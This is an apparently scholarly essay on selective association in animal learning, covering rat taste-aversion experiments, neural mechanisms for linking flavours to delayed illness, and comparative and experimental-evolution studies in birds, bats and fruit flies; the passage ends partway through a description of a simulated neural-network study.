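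Miller tested this possibility in experiments published in 1984. In one, he removed the drinking spout and recorded how much time the rats spent near where it had been. Rats that had been ill avoided the place if their licks there had produced a taste, but not if the licks had produced a light. Rats that had received shocks did the reverse.

In another experiment Miller replaced the spout with a tube that delivered saccharin into the mouth, and used pulses of white noise as the other cue, so the rats controlled neither cue. Rats conditioned with shock froze at the noise and reared up less often. Rats conditioned with illness gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads at the taste. Miller did not see freezing at the noise in the illness group, or gaping at the taste in the shock group. Since the crossed result appeared in several kinds of behaviour, a quirk of drinking cannot easily explain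 it.

Rats do sometimes avoid places after an injection of lithium. *LiCl-induced aversions to audiovisual cues as a function of response measure* describes four experiments with 312 rats, some of which were injected with concentrated lithium chloride as soon as they left one side of a two-compartment box. The rats later avoided that side, though the box held nothing to eat or drink. But injections of concentrated table salt had the same effect, so the discomfort of the injection may have mattered more than nausea. Like the mice that learned to avoid glass bottles, these rats show that animals can learn a pairing in one arrangement even if it is weak in another.

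A rat might also have learned to connect a sound with illness but failed to recall the connection. Animals that seem to have forgotten their training sometimes respond again after a reminder, such as a brief return to part of the original situation. Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984), in *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*, tested reminders in six experiments in which rats heard a tone once before receiving lithium. (This Miller is Ralph Miller, not Domjan's student.) The rats did not lick less when they heard the tone again, and reminders did not change this. The tone worked as a cue for shock and the lithium produced an aversion to a taste, so neither was ineffective in itself. The experiments independently support one part of the crossed result, the failure to connect a sound with illness.

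### Rats too young to know the pattern

These controls don't show where the selectivity comes from. García-Hoz's *On the Nature of Relations Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning* lists T. J. Testa among the theorists who see conditioning as a way of learning what causes what. In 1974 Testa argued that an adult rat might have learned from experience, before any experiment, which kinds of events go together. Every meal gives it a taste followed by sensations from the gut, whatever lights or sounds are present. Sights and sounds better predict other events outside the body, including things that hurt the skin. If Testa was right, selective association is real but results from ordinary learning and requires no inborn bias.

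An experimenter could test this by raising rats where lights came before stomach trouble as often as tastes did. Domjan thought this too hard to arrange, so his group used rats that had had little time to learn. In a study published in 1980, the experimenters squirted saccharin into the mouths of five-day-old pups as the taste cue. Pups of that age cannot yet see or hear, so the other cue was the feel of smooth cardboard underfoot. Separate groups received lithium or a shock to the skin. The experimenters then measured how much saccharin the pups swallowed, or how long they stayed on cardboard when the other half of the chamber had a terrycloth floor.

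Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin. It makes little sense to compare the sizes of the two aversions, because swallowing and standing on cardboard are different measures. But the effects of illness and shock can be compared for each cue, and neither punishment was more effective for both, so a difference in their overall strength can't explain both findings.

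Domjan and G. A. Gemberling found the same pattern in one-day-old pups in 1982. Lithium produced an aversion to saccharin if it came immediately after the taste, but not if it came 30 or 90 minutes later. Shock produced an aversion to the cardboard only if it came while the pup was still on it, and not immediately after the pup left. The failures serve as controls because the cue and the punishment were the same and only the timing of the punishment differed. The results also show that a rat can be selective about cues before it is able to link a taste with an illness that comes much later.

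The results from the pups are strong evidence against the idea that selectivity takes months of eating and drinking to develop, but they do not show that it is complete at birth. Spear, Kucharski and Miller (1989), in *The CS- effect in simple conditioning and stimulus selection during development*, report that very young rats seem more likely than older ones to avoid a taste that came before a foot shock. Surroundings that resembled the home nest also made young pups learn more about signals for foot shock and less about signals for illness, an effect the researchers did not find in adults. Experience or brain growth may therefore sharpen a preference already present in the first days of life.

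Failures to learn at this age also depend heavily on the procedure. Spear and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which pups two to four days old readily linked an odour with lithium or with an electric shock to the gut, but pups did not convincingly link it with a shock to the feet until they were nearly two weeks old. Spear's laboratory taught six-day-old pups to link an odour with foot shock in as few as two pairings by also exposing them to a second odour that no shock followed. A pup that shows no aversion to a taste after shock may likewise learn one under a better procedure, although this alone would not remove the difference between illness and shock.

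A one-day-old rat has already spent about three weeks in the womb, where it can learn. *Ketamine Blocks a Conditioned Taste Aversion (CTA) in Neonatal Rats* (Mickley, Schaldach and colleagues, 1998) reviews experiments in which researchers paired a chemical stimulus with lithium on day 17 of gestation. Two days later, the fetuses moved less when they were exposed to the stimulus again. When researchers paired a taste or odour with lithium on day 18 or day 20, the aversion could last for more than two weeks after birth.

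Mickley and colleagues gave pups saccharin and then lithium on the day they were born. Two weeks later, they painted some of an anaesthetised mother's nipples with saccharin and the others with water. Pups that had learned without interference from ketamine, the drug under study, avoided the nipples painted with saccharin. Other groups had received saccharin alone, lithium alone or neither, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the pairing from the effects of saccharin and lithium on their own.

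Experience before birth could therefore affect what a newborn learns easily. To explain the results with day-old pups, however, that experience would have to include tastes followed by illness and touches followed by pain, or something similar enough to produce the same associations. The fetal experiments used injections to pair taste with illness, so they give no evidence that this pairing occurs in an ordinary pregnancy. They also did not test touch and pain.

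Ordinary suckling is not an obvious source of the pattern either. *Evolution and Development of Dual Ingestion Systems in Mammals* describes experiments in which pups received flavoured milk through a tube in the mouth and then became ill. After one pairing, they avoided food with that flavour. Other pups received the same milk on the same part of the tongue while attached to a nipple. They became ill in the same way but showed no aversion. If this also holds in the first day or two of life, suckling gives a pup little chance to learn that tastes come before illness.

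Domjan concludes that selective associations probably have a strong genetic basis. For the youngest pups, this is more plausible than Testa's account, but it is inferred from how little they could have experienced, not from a direct test of inheritance.

### The size of the evidence base

Rescorla wrote in a 1988 review that later work had firmly established Garcia and Koelling's finding, and he cited the experiments in which Miller and Domjan gave rats both punishments. He still thought the finding might reflect differential sensitization or an association the animals had before the experiment. Domjan objects that his laboratory had dealt with both points, and his objection about sensitization is well supported. The pup studies make an association learned after birth unlikely, but they don't rule out an inborn one, which would be hard to distinguish from preparedness.

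Bitterman remained unconvinced. In 2006 he called some of the field's procedures "terribly crude", arguing that experimenters cannot control when food in the gut or a slow poison takes effect. Domjan points out that Bitterman had little more control over timing in his own experiments, which let honeybees fly freely to a feeding station.

Few other researchers have repeated the full comparison. Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the Selective Associations Biological Constraint on Learning*, cite psychologist Vincent LoLordo's 1979 criterion that several stimuli must have an equal opportunity to control a response, and the consequence must determine which is most effective. An experiment on taste and illness alone cannot meet this criterion, even with careful controls for sensitization. Garcia's group published two papers with the complete two-by-two design and Domjan's published five,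 so much of the controlled evidence comes from one laboratory.

Allowing for papers he may have missed, Domjan puts the number of studies of the bright-noisy-water effect at fewer than a dozen, compared with about three thousand published reports on conditioned taste aversion. He attributes the shortage to the fact that comparing learning about illness with learning about pain makes little sense to anyone who starts from an animal's life in the wild. Learning about illness belongs to the study of how animals choose food, and learning about pain to the study of how they defend themselves against predators. Only psychologists who wanted to know whether all learning follows the same laws had a reason to put both into one experiment.

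## How the brain links a flavour to illness that comes later

A rat that falls ill an hour after drinking learns to avoid the drink, even though it has since groomed, walked about its cage and heard doors open and close. If learning favoured the most recent event, the rat would avoid whatever was around it when the nausea began. Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for the task of finding which earlier event led to an outcome. A long delay makes the task harder because more events could be the cause.

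### Delays of minutes and hours

In 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling gave rats saccharin solution and then, after various intervals, injected them with apomorphine, a drug that causes sickness. Garcia reported that delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on the aversion, and Davidson and Riley note that rats still acquired one when the injection came 75 minutes after the saccharin. Earlier experiments with lights, sounds, food and shock had led psychologists to expect little or no learning when the delay was longer than a few seconds.

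Rats could also link a flavour to a later outcome when that outcome was beneficial. In a follow-up, Garcia's group gave sweet water to thiamine-deficient rats and later injected them with the vitamin. The rats came to drink more of the sweet water, and a 30-minute delay before the injection again made little difference.

Other researchers found that rats could learn over much longer delays. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats sick by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats learned to avoid saccharin they had drunk up to nine hours earlier. The longest delay at which rats still learn varies with the procedure, however. Kalat and Rozin poisoned rats six hours after the animals drank a sugar solution, and the rats acquired no significant aversion to it.

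*Taste aversion learning despite long delays* (Kwok and Boakes, 2015) describes a 1970 experiment by Nachman in which rats learned to avoid a drink because of its high or low temperature, even though they became ill well after the liquid must have reached body temperature. This is the best evidence against Bitterman's idea that a taste lasts until the sickness begins.

Kwok and Boakes also doubt that unusually durable memories for tastes explain how rats link a taste to later illness, because rats learn to connect two tastes only when they come no more than a few seconds apart. Rats seem able to connect a taste with illness long after they can no longer connect it with another taste.

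### Revusky's proposal

In 1971 the psychologist Revusky proposed that a delay impairs learning because other events compete for association with the cue or the consequence, rather than because time passes. He called this competition *concurrent interference*. A rat that receives a shock some minutes after a tone has seen and heard many other things since, and any of them would make a good cue for shock. Sights and sounds make poor cues for illness, so they interfere little when a rat falls ill an hour after drinking, and the rat has probably tasted very little else in that time. On this theory, rats can learn to link a flavour to illness over long delays because their associations are selective.

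The theory predicts that a second taste during the delay will interfere with learning an aversion to the first. Revusky gave rats saccharin, followed 15 minutes later by either vinegar solution or water, and injected them with lithium chloride 75 minutes after the saccharin. The vinegar weakened the aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more.

Kwok, Harris and Boakes (2016), in *Timing of interfering events in one-trial serial overshadowing of a taste aversion*, varied when the second taste came. Their rats drank sugar solution and received lithium 65 minutes later. Some rats also drank sour, dilute hydrochloric acid either 10 or 50 minutes after the sugar. The acid reduced the aversion to sugar in both groups, but more in the rats that drank it at 50 minutes. Those rats also avoided the acid more strongly, as one would expect if the two tastes had competed.

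Another group in the same experiment spent five minutes in an unfamiliar steel cage just before the injection, and these rats also acquired a weaker aversion to sugar. A place can therefore compete with a taste if it is new and the rat encounters it just before the injection. Revusky had allowed for some interference from such cues, so the result does not refute the theory, but it suggests that selectivity is a matter of degree.

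A more serious difficulty is that aversions weaken with delay even if the rat tastes nothing in the interval. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, thought it unlikely that an accumulation of sights and sounds was responsible, because in their earlier work even three new and distinctive solutions had interfered relatively little. Kwok and Boakes have since suggested that the ordinary food in a rat's cage might interfere during the delay, though this explanation was post hoc.

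Kalat and Rozin proposed instead that the rat spends the delay learning that the drink is safe. To test this, they gave some rats the same new solution twice, four hours and half an hour before poisoning them, and gave others only the later drink. If delay weakens learning because the memory fades, the extra drink should not have weakened the aversion. But the rats that drank twice acquired a weaker aversion in three experiments with these intervals and in a fourth with shorter ones. Rats also acquired a weaker aversion to a solution they had drunk once, three weeks before. They evidently still remembered it, so forgetting is a poor explanation for a failure to learn after six hours.

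Selectivity alone is not enough for learning over a delay. The day-old pups in Domjan's laboratory were selective, but they learned about a taste only if illness followed at once. Domjan reports that in young rats the ability to learn over long delays develops alongside other forms of working memory, which holds information briefly for use. Selectivity may reduce the number of competing cues, as Revusky thought, but the animal still needs some way to remember the taste until illness begins.

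Smell gives a similar result in adults. Garcia reported that rats learned to avoid an odour if illness followed at once, but not if it came 30 minutes later. If a taste had accompanied the same odour, however, rats later avoided the odour on its own even when the same kind of illness had come two hours after it. The taste helped the rats learn about the odour instead of competing with it.

### Following flavour cells through the delay

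These experiments measured what the animals drank, so they gave only indirect evidence of what happened in the brain. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues recorded brain activity in mice as the animals drank, fell ill and later tasted the flavour again (*A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, 2025).

The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which some had drunk on the four previous days and which was new to the others. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected them all with lithium chloride. In a choice test two days after that, the mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water. Because both groups had the same drink and the same poison, the researchers could look for brain activity that went with the difference in learning.

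The researchers first mapped activity across the whole brain by staining for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. The central amygdala stood out because it responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one during drinking, during the illness and at the test. Earlier research had linked the amygdala to associative learning.

The central amygdala receives signals about illness from the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. Some neurons there, called CGRP neurons after a signalling molecule they make, become active after a dose of lithium and connect directly to cells in the central amygdala. Zimmerman and colleagues altered these neurons so that laser light would activate them. When they activated the neurons 30 minutes after the mice drank, without giving any poison, the mice came to avoid the new flavour but not the familiar one. Suppressing the neurons' connections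 to the central amygdala during a real illness weakened the learning but did not abolish it, so other routes must contribute.

The researchers considered three ways in which the brain could join a flavour to an illness half an hour later:

1. The cells that respond to the flavour keep firing until the illness begins.
2. Those cells fall quiet, and the malaise signal reactivates them.
3. The malaise signal activates different cells, which join the memory of the flavour later.

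The researchers could not decide between these by staining for Fos, which gives only one snapshot of each mouse, so they implanted fine probes that followed the same cells for days. They recorded an average of 138 cells in the central amygdala of each mouse. During the drinking session, one spout supplied the new flavour and another supplied water. The mice then spent the 30-minute delay in a different chamber before the illness or the laser stimulation began.

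The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded cells, and water activated 11%. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17%. Almost all the cells, including those that had responded to the flavour, became less active once the drinking ended, which is evidence against continuous firing. As the second hypothesis predicts, each burst of CGRP stimulation then reactivated the flavour cells and had little effect on the cells that responded to water.

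Two days later, the flavour cells that had reacted most to the stimulation responded more strongly to the flavour than they had at first. The researchers found no such relationship among the other cells, though they would have expected one if the illness had recruited new cells. Lithium also reactivated the flavour cells more than other cells, but not in mice whose CGRP neurons the researchers had destroyed. Those mice also learned less.

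When no illness followed, the response to the flavour shrank as the mice got used to it, and the pattern of activity became more like the pattern for water. This fits Kalat and Rozin's idea that an animal reclassifies a harmless drink without forgetting it. But the recordings compared responses across days, so they do not show whether reclassification weakens learning during the first few hours.

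### What keeps the cells ready

If the flavour cells are quiet during the delay, something other than their firing must mark them for reactivation. Neuroscientists call such a mark an *eligibility trace*, a temporary change left by recent activity that makes a cell or connection easier to modify when an outcome arrives. Zimmerman and colleagues identified a candidate, protein kinase A, an enzyme that can trigger longer-lasting changes in a neuron's excitability. Its activity in the central amygdala rose sharply when mice drank a new flavour and hardly at all when the flavour was familiar.

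The rise lasted only tens of seconds, so it could bridge a half-hour delay only through slower effects, which the researchers presumed but did not measure. In a commentary on the study, Carter (2025) asked whether blocking the enzyme would reduce the reactivation, and whether the cells stay unusually excitable for as long as mice can still link the flavour to illness. These questions remain open, so it is plausible but not yet established that the enzyme serves as the trace.

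Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) tested another candidate, acetylcholine, by interfering with it in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*. Acetylcholine is a chemical messenger that can change how readily neurons respond to other signals. A group of parabrachial neurons that overlaps with the CGRP neurons releases it in the central amygdala when an animal drinks something new and again when the animal later feels ill. In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine made central amygdala cells more responsive to glutamate, the messenger CGRP neurons use to excite them. The effect lasted long enough that it could help link a flavour to later illness.

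Fleming and colleagues reduced the acetylcholine signal genetically and controlled the neurons with light, and showed that the signal helps animals acquire the aversion. Without it, the central amygdala did not show key changes that normally accompany the learning. These interventions are better evidence of a causal role than recordings alone. However, acetylcholine activated cells throughout the central amygdala, so some other mark is probably also needed to distinguish the cells that responded to the flavour.

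The longest delay an animal can bridge between a taste and an unpleasant signal may depend on which neurons carry the signal. In *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2026) stimulated neurons in the median raphe, a region of the midbrain, while mice ate fatty food, and the mice ate less of it the next day. The same stimulation 30 minutes before or after the meal had no such effect, whereas stimulating CGRP neurons 30 minutes after a drink was enough to produce an aversion.

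### Why a longer trace does not explain selectivity

Zimmerman and colleagues compared new flavours with familiar ones, and flavours with water, but did not test lights or sounds as cues, or shock as a consequence. The mice waited in a different chamber, but this was to keep the place where they drank from affecting the later recordings. The study therefore explains more about delay and novelty than about the crossed result of 1966. Novelty could make any cue easier to learn about, whatever followed it. It is also not essential, since Garcia cites aversions to familiar foods or drinks in rats, coyotes, hawks and children.

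A simple calculation shows why a lasting trace is not enough. Suppose every cue leaves a trace that fades with time *t* as *e*^(−*t*/τ), where a larger τ means slower fading, and the amount learned is proportional to the trace left when the illness begins. If τ is 60 minutes, a taste from an hour before the illness has a trace of 0.37 and a noise from five minutes before has one of 0.92, so the rat should learn more about the noise. Raising τ to ten hours changes the values to 0.90 and 0.99, but the noise still has the stronger trace, as the more recent cue always does if both traces start out equal.

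To make the taste win, the calculation needs another factor, *s*, for how well a cue suits a consequence:

amount learned = *s*(cue, consequence) × *e*^(−*t*/τ)

If τ is 60 minutes and *s* is 1 for taste and illness but 0.1 for noise and illness, the taste scores 0.37 and the noise 0.09. A stronger initial trace for tastes could not replace *s*, because *s* has to favour the noise when shock follows.

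It is unclear what in the brain corresponds to *s*. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, considers the problem at the synapse, the junction between two neurons. In standard experiments a synapse changes only if the neurons on either side of it fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Slower processes can extend this window to seconds, but a rule based on timing alone would still strengthen the wrong connections, because so many other events come closer to the illness than the meal does. Gershman suggests that either the relevant synapses receive input only from neurons whose stimuli are eligible, or a synapse can somehow ignore ineligible inputs. In 2022 he wrote that researchers studying synaptic plasticity had not systematically investigated either possibility.

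Ten years before the mouse recordings, Kwok and Boakes proposed a similar idea at the level of behaviour. They speculated that nausea activates a whole set of memories, those of food more strongly than others. The recordings support the idea that malaise reactivates the traces of earlier events, but they do not show whether it favours food over sights and sounds. Such a bias would explain why animals link illness to flavours more readily than to other cues.

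Wiring might explain why animals link flavours to later illness more readily than sounds, if new flavours leave a trace in the amygdala, where the malaise signal arrives, and new sounds do not. However, sounds do reach the amygdala. Gershman describes experiments in which fear conditioning strengthened synapses in its lateral part as animals learned to fear a cue. The difference in wiring would therefore have to be between cells or connections within the amygdala. To look for it, researchers could play mice a new sound instead of giving them a new flavour, stimulate the CGRP neurons half an hour later and check whether the cells that had responded to the sound become active again.

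## Birds, bats and experimentally evolved flies: where the preference comes from

Rats recognise food largely by taste, so animals that rely on other senses offer a test of Garcia's evolutionary explanation. If natural selection tied illness to the sense an animal uses to choose food, an animal that feeds by sight should link illness to the look of food. Pounds (1981), in *Inter- and Intra-sensory Modality Stimulus Scaling*, argued that a concept like preparedness is useful only if it supports predictions of this kind.

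### Blue water and sour water

In 1971, Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral tested whether birds rank cues differently from rats. They expected a difference because birds have highly developed eyes and a comparatively poor sense of taste. They gave separate groups of rats and bobwhite quail water that was sour, blue, or both, and half an hour later injected the animals with cyclophosphamide, a drug that made them ill. Both species learned to avoid the sour taste after a single trial, but only the quail also learned to avoid water that was blue without being sour. For the quail, colour was a stronger cue than taste.

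So taste is not the best cue for illness in every animal. But the experiment tested two cues in two species with only one consequence, illness. The rats may have ignored the blue water because they hardly noticed the colour. Without a group that received shocks after drinking it, nobody could tell whether blue was a poor cue for illness in particular.

Rats can learn to associate the look of food with illness. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that illness gave rats a stronger aversion to the appearance of the food than to the appearance of the food bin or the feeding chamber. They were testing a proposal by Testa and Ternes that a cue is easier to link with illness if it is close to the food in space. Garcia and Koelling's lamp was at a disadvantage because its light, unlike the taste, was not in the water. That disadvantage can't by itself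 explain their crossed result, since the same lamp was a better cue than the taste when shock followed.

An animal that seems unable to use a cue may fail only because a stronger cue is present. Martin (1974), in *Reciprocal Effects of Latent Inhibition Between Taste and Visual Cues*, compared quail with guinea pigs, rodents that can learn to avoid both colours and tastes but form stronger aversions to tastes. The guinea pigs had saccharin as the strong cue and red water as the weak one, while the quail had blue water as the strong cue and sour water as the weak one. Both species learned to avoid the weak cue when the only other cue was the taste or colour of tap water, but not when the strong cue was also present before the illness.

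Martin also exposed some animals to the strong cue for up to sixteen days before the poisoning. These animals did not learn to avoid the strong cue, but its presence still kept them from learning about the weak one.

Work on domestic chicks supports the same conclusion. Gaston (1980) reported that chicks normally relied mainly on vision when they learned to avoid food that had preceded illness. But when one half of the brain lost its main visual input, that half could link a new taste with illness, so the chicks evidently had the means to learn about taste.

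### Pigeons do not fit neatly

Australian experiments described by Garcia suggest that feeding by sight is not enough to make colour the best cue for illness. Pigeons feed by sight, as quail do, yet blue water was a poor cue for poisoned pigeons and salty water was a good one. When the water was both blue and salty, the pigeons later avoided blue water even without the salt.

Hawks behaved similarly. Those poisoned after eating a black mouse refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted different, they recoiled from the next black mouse on sight but readily ate white ones. The taste seems to have helped the hawks learn which colour to avoid. An animal may therefore recognise dangerous food by sight from a distance but still need taste to learn that it is dangerous.

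Pounds thought that studies of birds had produced conflicting results partly because they used cues of different strengths. A strong dye will produce a stronger aversion than a weak acid whatever the animal's evolutionary history. He therefore looked for concentrations of salt, acid and red dye that reduced pigeons' drinking by the same amount when new to the birds. He paired these solutions with lithium chloride and tested the birds twice later. Stronger colours and flavours produced stronger aversions, but matched colours and flavours produced aversions of similar size. Pounds also found no sign that taste either overshadowed colour or helped the pigeons learn about it, which conflicts with the Australian result.

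Matching the cues removes initial differences in how noticeable or off-putting they were. A special link between colour and illness should have survived the matching, so the result counts against such a link in pigeons. Concentration is a less plausible explanation for the difference between rats and quail, because both species received the same solutions and only the quail relied more on the blue colour as a cue for illness. The way a species feeds probably matters, but it does not reliably predict the best cue for illness across birds.

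### Lights for food and tones for shock

None of these studies used a second kind of consequence, so none could demonstrate selective association. Vincent LoLordo's group demonstrated it in pigeons, using food and shock. In a 1973 experiment that Weiss and Panlilio review, Foree and LoLordo trained hungry pigeons to press a treadle during a five-second signal made up of a red light and a 440-hertz tone. Pressing earned grain for one group and prevented a shock for the other. They then presented the light and the tone separately. The pigeons that had worked for grain pressed often during the light and seldom during the tone, while those that had avoided shock pressed more during the tone.

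In *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo found the same crossed pattern when food or shock arrived regardless of what the birds did. Pigeons trained with food pecked at the red light, and pigeons trained with shock raised their heads and pranced when the tone sounded. Control groups that received the signals and the food or shock at unrelated times showed no selective association, which makes sensitization an unlikely explanation.

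Both experiments have the full two-by-two design. Schindler and Weiss obtained the same pattern in 1982 with rats that pressed a lever for food or to postpone shock. The pattern therefore can't come from a way of feeding that only pigeons have, even though it fits a bird that looks for grain and might hear a predator before seeing it.

Weiss and Panlilio argue that the deciding factor is whether the signal marks a better or worse situation than its absence, rather than food or shock as such. In one experiment, ten rats worked for food. One group received food only while a light and tone were on together. The other could turn this signal off by pressing, and received food only while it was off. The signal therefore marked the better situation for the first group and the worse one for the second, although all the rats pressed at similar rates while it was on. When the researchers tested the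 light and tone separately, the light accounted for 65% of responses in the first group and 39.6% in the second, and the two groups' scores did not overlap.

A companion experiment used only shock. While the signal was on, every rat could press the lever to postpone the next shock by 25 seconds. For some rats, the periods without the signal were safe, so the signal marked a change for the worse. These rats made almost 80% of their test responses during the tone. For the others, the periods without the signal brought unavoidable shocks and further shocks for pressing, so the signal marked a relative improvement. These rats responded almost entirely to the light, even though they had received shocks while it was on.

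Pigeons gave similar results with shock alone. With food alone, pigeons responded more to the tone when the signal predicted a worse outcome, but the tone did not become the stronger cue. The preference also depends on the individual's history, because rats could overcome it if researchers first trained them on the less preferred cue by itself.

These experiments show that the cue an animal links to a consequence can depend on something as abstract as whether the consequence is better or worse than the alternative. This can't explain Garcia and Koelling's result, because illness and shock are both bad, yet rats linked them to different cues. Selective associations may therefore have more than one cause.

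### Flower bats and hunting bats

Some closely related bats have different diets, which makes them useful for comparison. *“Prepared learning” in bats*, a 2016 blog post by a bat researcher, discusses York Winter's hypothesis that animals that eat stationary food should quickly learn places, while those that hunt moving prey should quickly learn how the prey looks or sounds.

The bat *Glossophaga soricina* drinks nectar and may return to the same flower thirty times in a night. It can learn the location of food immediately. Stich and Winter had these bats choose between two very different shapes that swapped sides, with food at only one of the shapes. The bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time because they kept relying on location. When Gerald Carter and two colleagues moved a feeder a few feet, the bats hovered at its old position before approaching it, even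 though its smell and shape still marked it clearly.

*Myotis nattereri*, which eats insects, did the opposite. One bat slipped into a round bowl of mealworms by accident and kept returning to it, even after the experimenter, Björn Siemers, moved and emptied it. When Siemers offered the bat a choice between the empty round bowl and a square one with about 250 live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl twenty times and the square one twice. Another group later trained four more bats of this species to associate shapes with food.

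The contrast fits the way the two species feed, but the consequence was food in every case, so the flower bats may be better at learning places for any purpose. The post proposes a test with a second consequence, since an insect-eating bat might learn a location more quickly as a hiding place than as a source of food.

All comparisons between species are also limited because species differ in many ways at once. Quail and rats, or nectar-feeding and insect-eating bats, differ in much more than diet, and researchers cannot rerun their evolution with one thing changed.

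### A model of reliability

Researchers can come close to doing this with fruit flies. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) uses the example of a seed-eating bird to distinguish experimental evolution from ordinary selective breeding. A breeder who wants larger beaks mates the birds with the largest beaks. This shows that beak size can be inherited, but reveals little about why large beaks evolve in nature. In experimental evolution, the researcher gives some populations large seeds and others small seeds, lets them breed for many generations, and sees whether their beaks diverge. Because the environment does the selecting, the experiment tests an idea about what causes large beaks to evolve.

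Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens used this method in a 2014 study of prepared learning. In a news item from her university, the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Dunlap called earlier explanations of prepared learning "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning that they were made with hindsight (UMSL, 2014).

Dunlap and Stephens proposed that the important part of the history is *reliability*, or how consistently a cue has gone together with a consequence. A simplified calculation shows why this should matter. Suppose a fly must choose between two places to lay its eggs, and its eggs survive at only one of them. The places differ in colour and smell. Earlier, the fly tasted something bitter together with one colour and one smell. Let *r* be the probability that avoiding a cue that went with the bitter taste leads the fly to the good site. A fly that learns nothing chooses correctly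 half the time, so learning about a cue pays if

*r* − ½ > *k*

where *k* is the cost of learning, measured in the same units. The cost is real: Burnham and colleagues cite experiments in which flies that had evolved to learn better were worse at competing with other flies for survival.

The table shows how often each of three kinds of fly would choose the good site, before subtracting any cost. One kind learns only about colour, another only about smell, and the third gives both equal weight and chooses at random when they conflict.

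| Reliability of colour | Reliability of smell | Learns colour | Learns smell | Learns both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| ½ | 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ½ | ½ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, the fly that learns both cues does worse than the one that learns only colour. The cues agree half the time, and the fly that learns both is then always right. The rest of the time they conflict, so it has to guess and is right in only half of those cases. Selection should therefore strengthen learning about the reliable cue and weaken learning about the unreliable one. When neither cue is reliable, learning is a disadvantage if it uses any resources.

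### Forty generations of flies

The experiment had the same four kinds of environment. According to the post on bats, Dunlap and Stephens let flies choose between two egg-laying sites that differed in colour and odour, and used quinine, a bitter chemical, as the warning. In one environment, colour always indicated quinine and odour was half as reliable. In another, this was reversed. In the third, both cues were reliable, and in the fourth, neither was. Ten populations evolved in each environment for forty generations.

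The researchers then tested the flies' learning. Where only odour had been reliable, the flies had become more sensitive to pairings of quinine with odour and less sensitive to pairings with colour. Learning had also changed in line with the reliability of the cues in the other environments. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015), a review of what animals know without having learned it, cites the experiment as support for the idea that the reliability of cues over a species' history shapes what it learns.

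This is much stronger evidence about origins than a comparison between species. Researchers could only infer an inherited bias in the newborn rat pups from how little the animals had experienced. Dunlap and Stephens set the ancestral history themselves and observed the preference follow it, much as a researcher might change a neural network's pretraining. The result shows that a history of reliable pairings can produce a prepared association, which makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that such a history produced the rat's link between taste and illness.

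The fly experiment also leaves half of Garcia and Koelling's table untested, because the flies' history and the cue varied but the consequence was always quinine. Flies from the odour environment may have evolved to link odours more readily with quinine specifically. Or they may have evolved to pay more attention to odours in general, which would be a bias towards one cue rather than a selective association. In that case, they would also learn more easily that an odour signals shock or sugar.

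*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) offers a framework in which either change could occur. In this framework, animals inherit filters that determine what they notice, and rates at which their memories strengthen and fade. In one example, a memory gains 1 unit whenever an event occurs, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. The memory of an event that happens every five minutes becomes permanent in 30 to 40 minutes, but the memory of an hourly event never does, because it fades completely between occurrences. To learn permanently from a single meal, an animal would need a gain of at least 4 units.

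If evolution made the flies more sensitive to odours regardless of what followed them, they would have a general preference for odours. To produce Garcia and Koelling's pattern, their sensitivity would have to depend on the combination of cue and consequence. Lotem and Halpern describe the evolved flies as more sensitive to the more reliable stimulus, which is compatible with either possibility.

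An experimenter could separate these possibilities by training the evolved flies with a different consequence, or by evolving new populations in which colour reliably signals one danger and odour another. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the group lost its original evolved populations when the pandemic closed the laboratory. The group had already used some of them to study questions including how learning generalises, and was still analysing the data.

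### Networks that evolve their own way of learning

Simulated populations are easier to keep than live ones and can pass through far more generations. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) used a simulated population to ask how evolution might produce learning that draws on more than rewards. They cite Garcia's rats as an example of such learning.

Each simulated agent was a small neural network that had to reach a target on a flat surface in ten steps. It saw the target's position relative to itself, but the researchers had rotated its view by an unknown angle, so a target that appeared to be ahead might be to the left. The angle stayed the same for fifty attempts and then changed. No fixed response could work for every angle, so the agent had to learn the rotation again after each change. After each attempt, it received a reward of 1 minus its remaining distance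 from the target.

An agent could learn in two ways. One was a standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusted the network's weights according to the reward. The other was *neuromodulation*, in which one part of the network calculates changes to the weights in another part:

Δ*w* = *ηβ*(*ŵ* − *w*)

Here *w* is a weight's present value and *ŵ* is a target value that the network computes. The factor *η* sets the step size for a whole group of connections, and *β* adjusts it for each connection. The researchers hid the reward from this second mechanism, which could use only what the agent saw and how it had moved. That information was enough in principle, since an agent can work out how its view is rotated by moving and watching the target shift.

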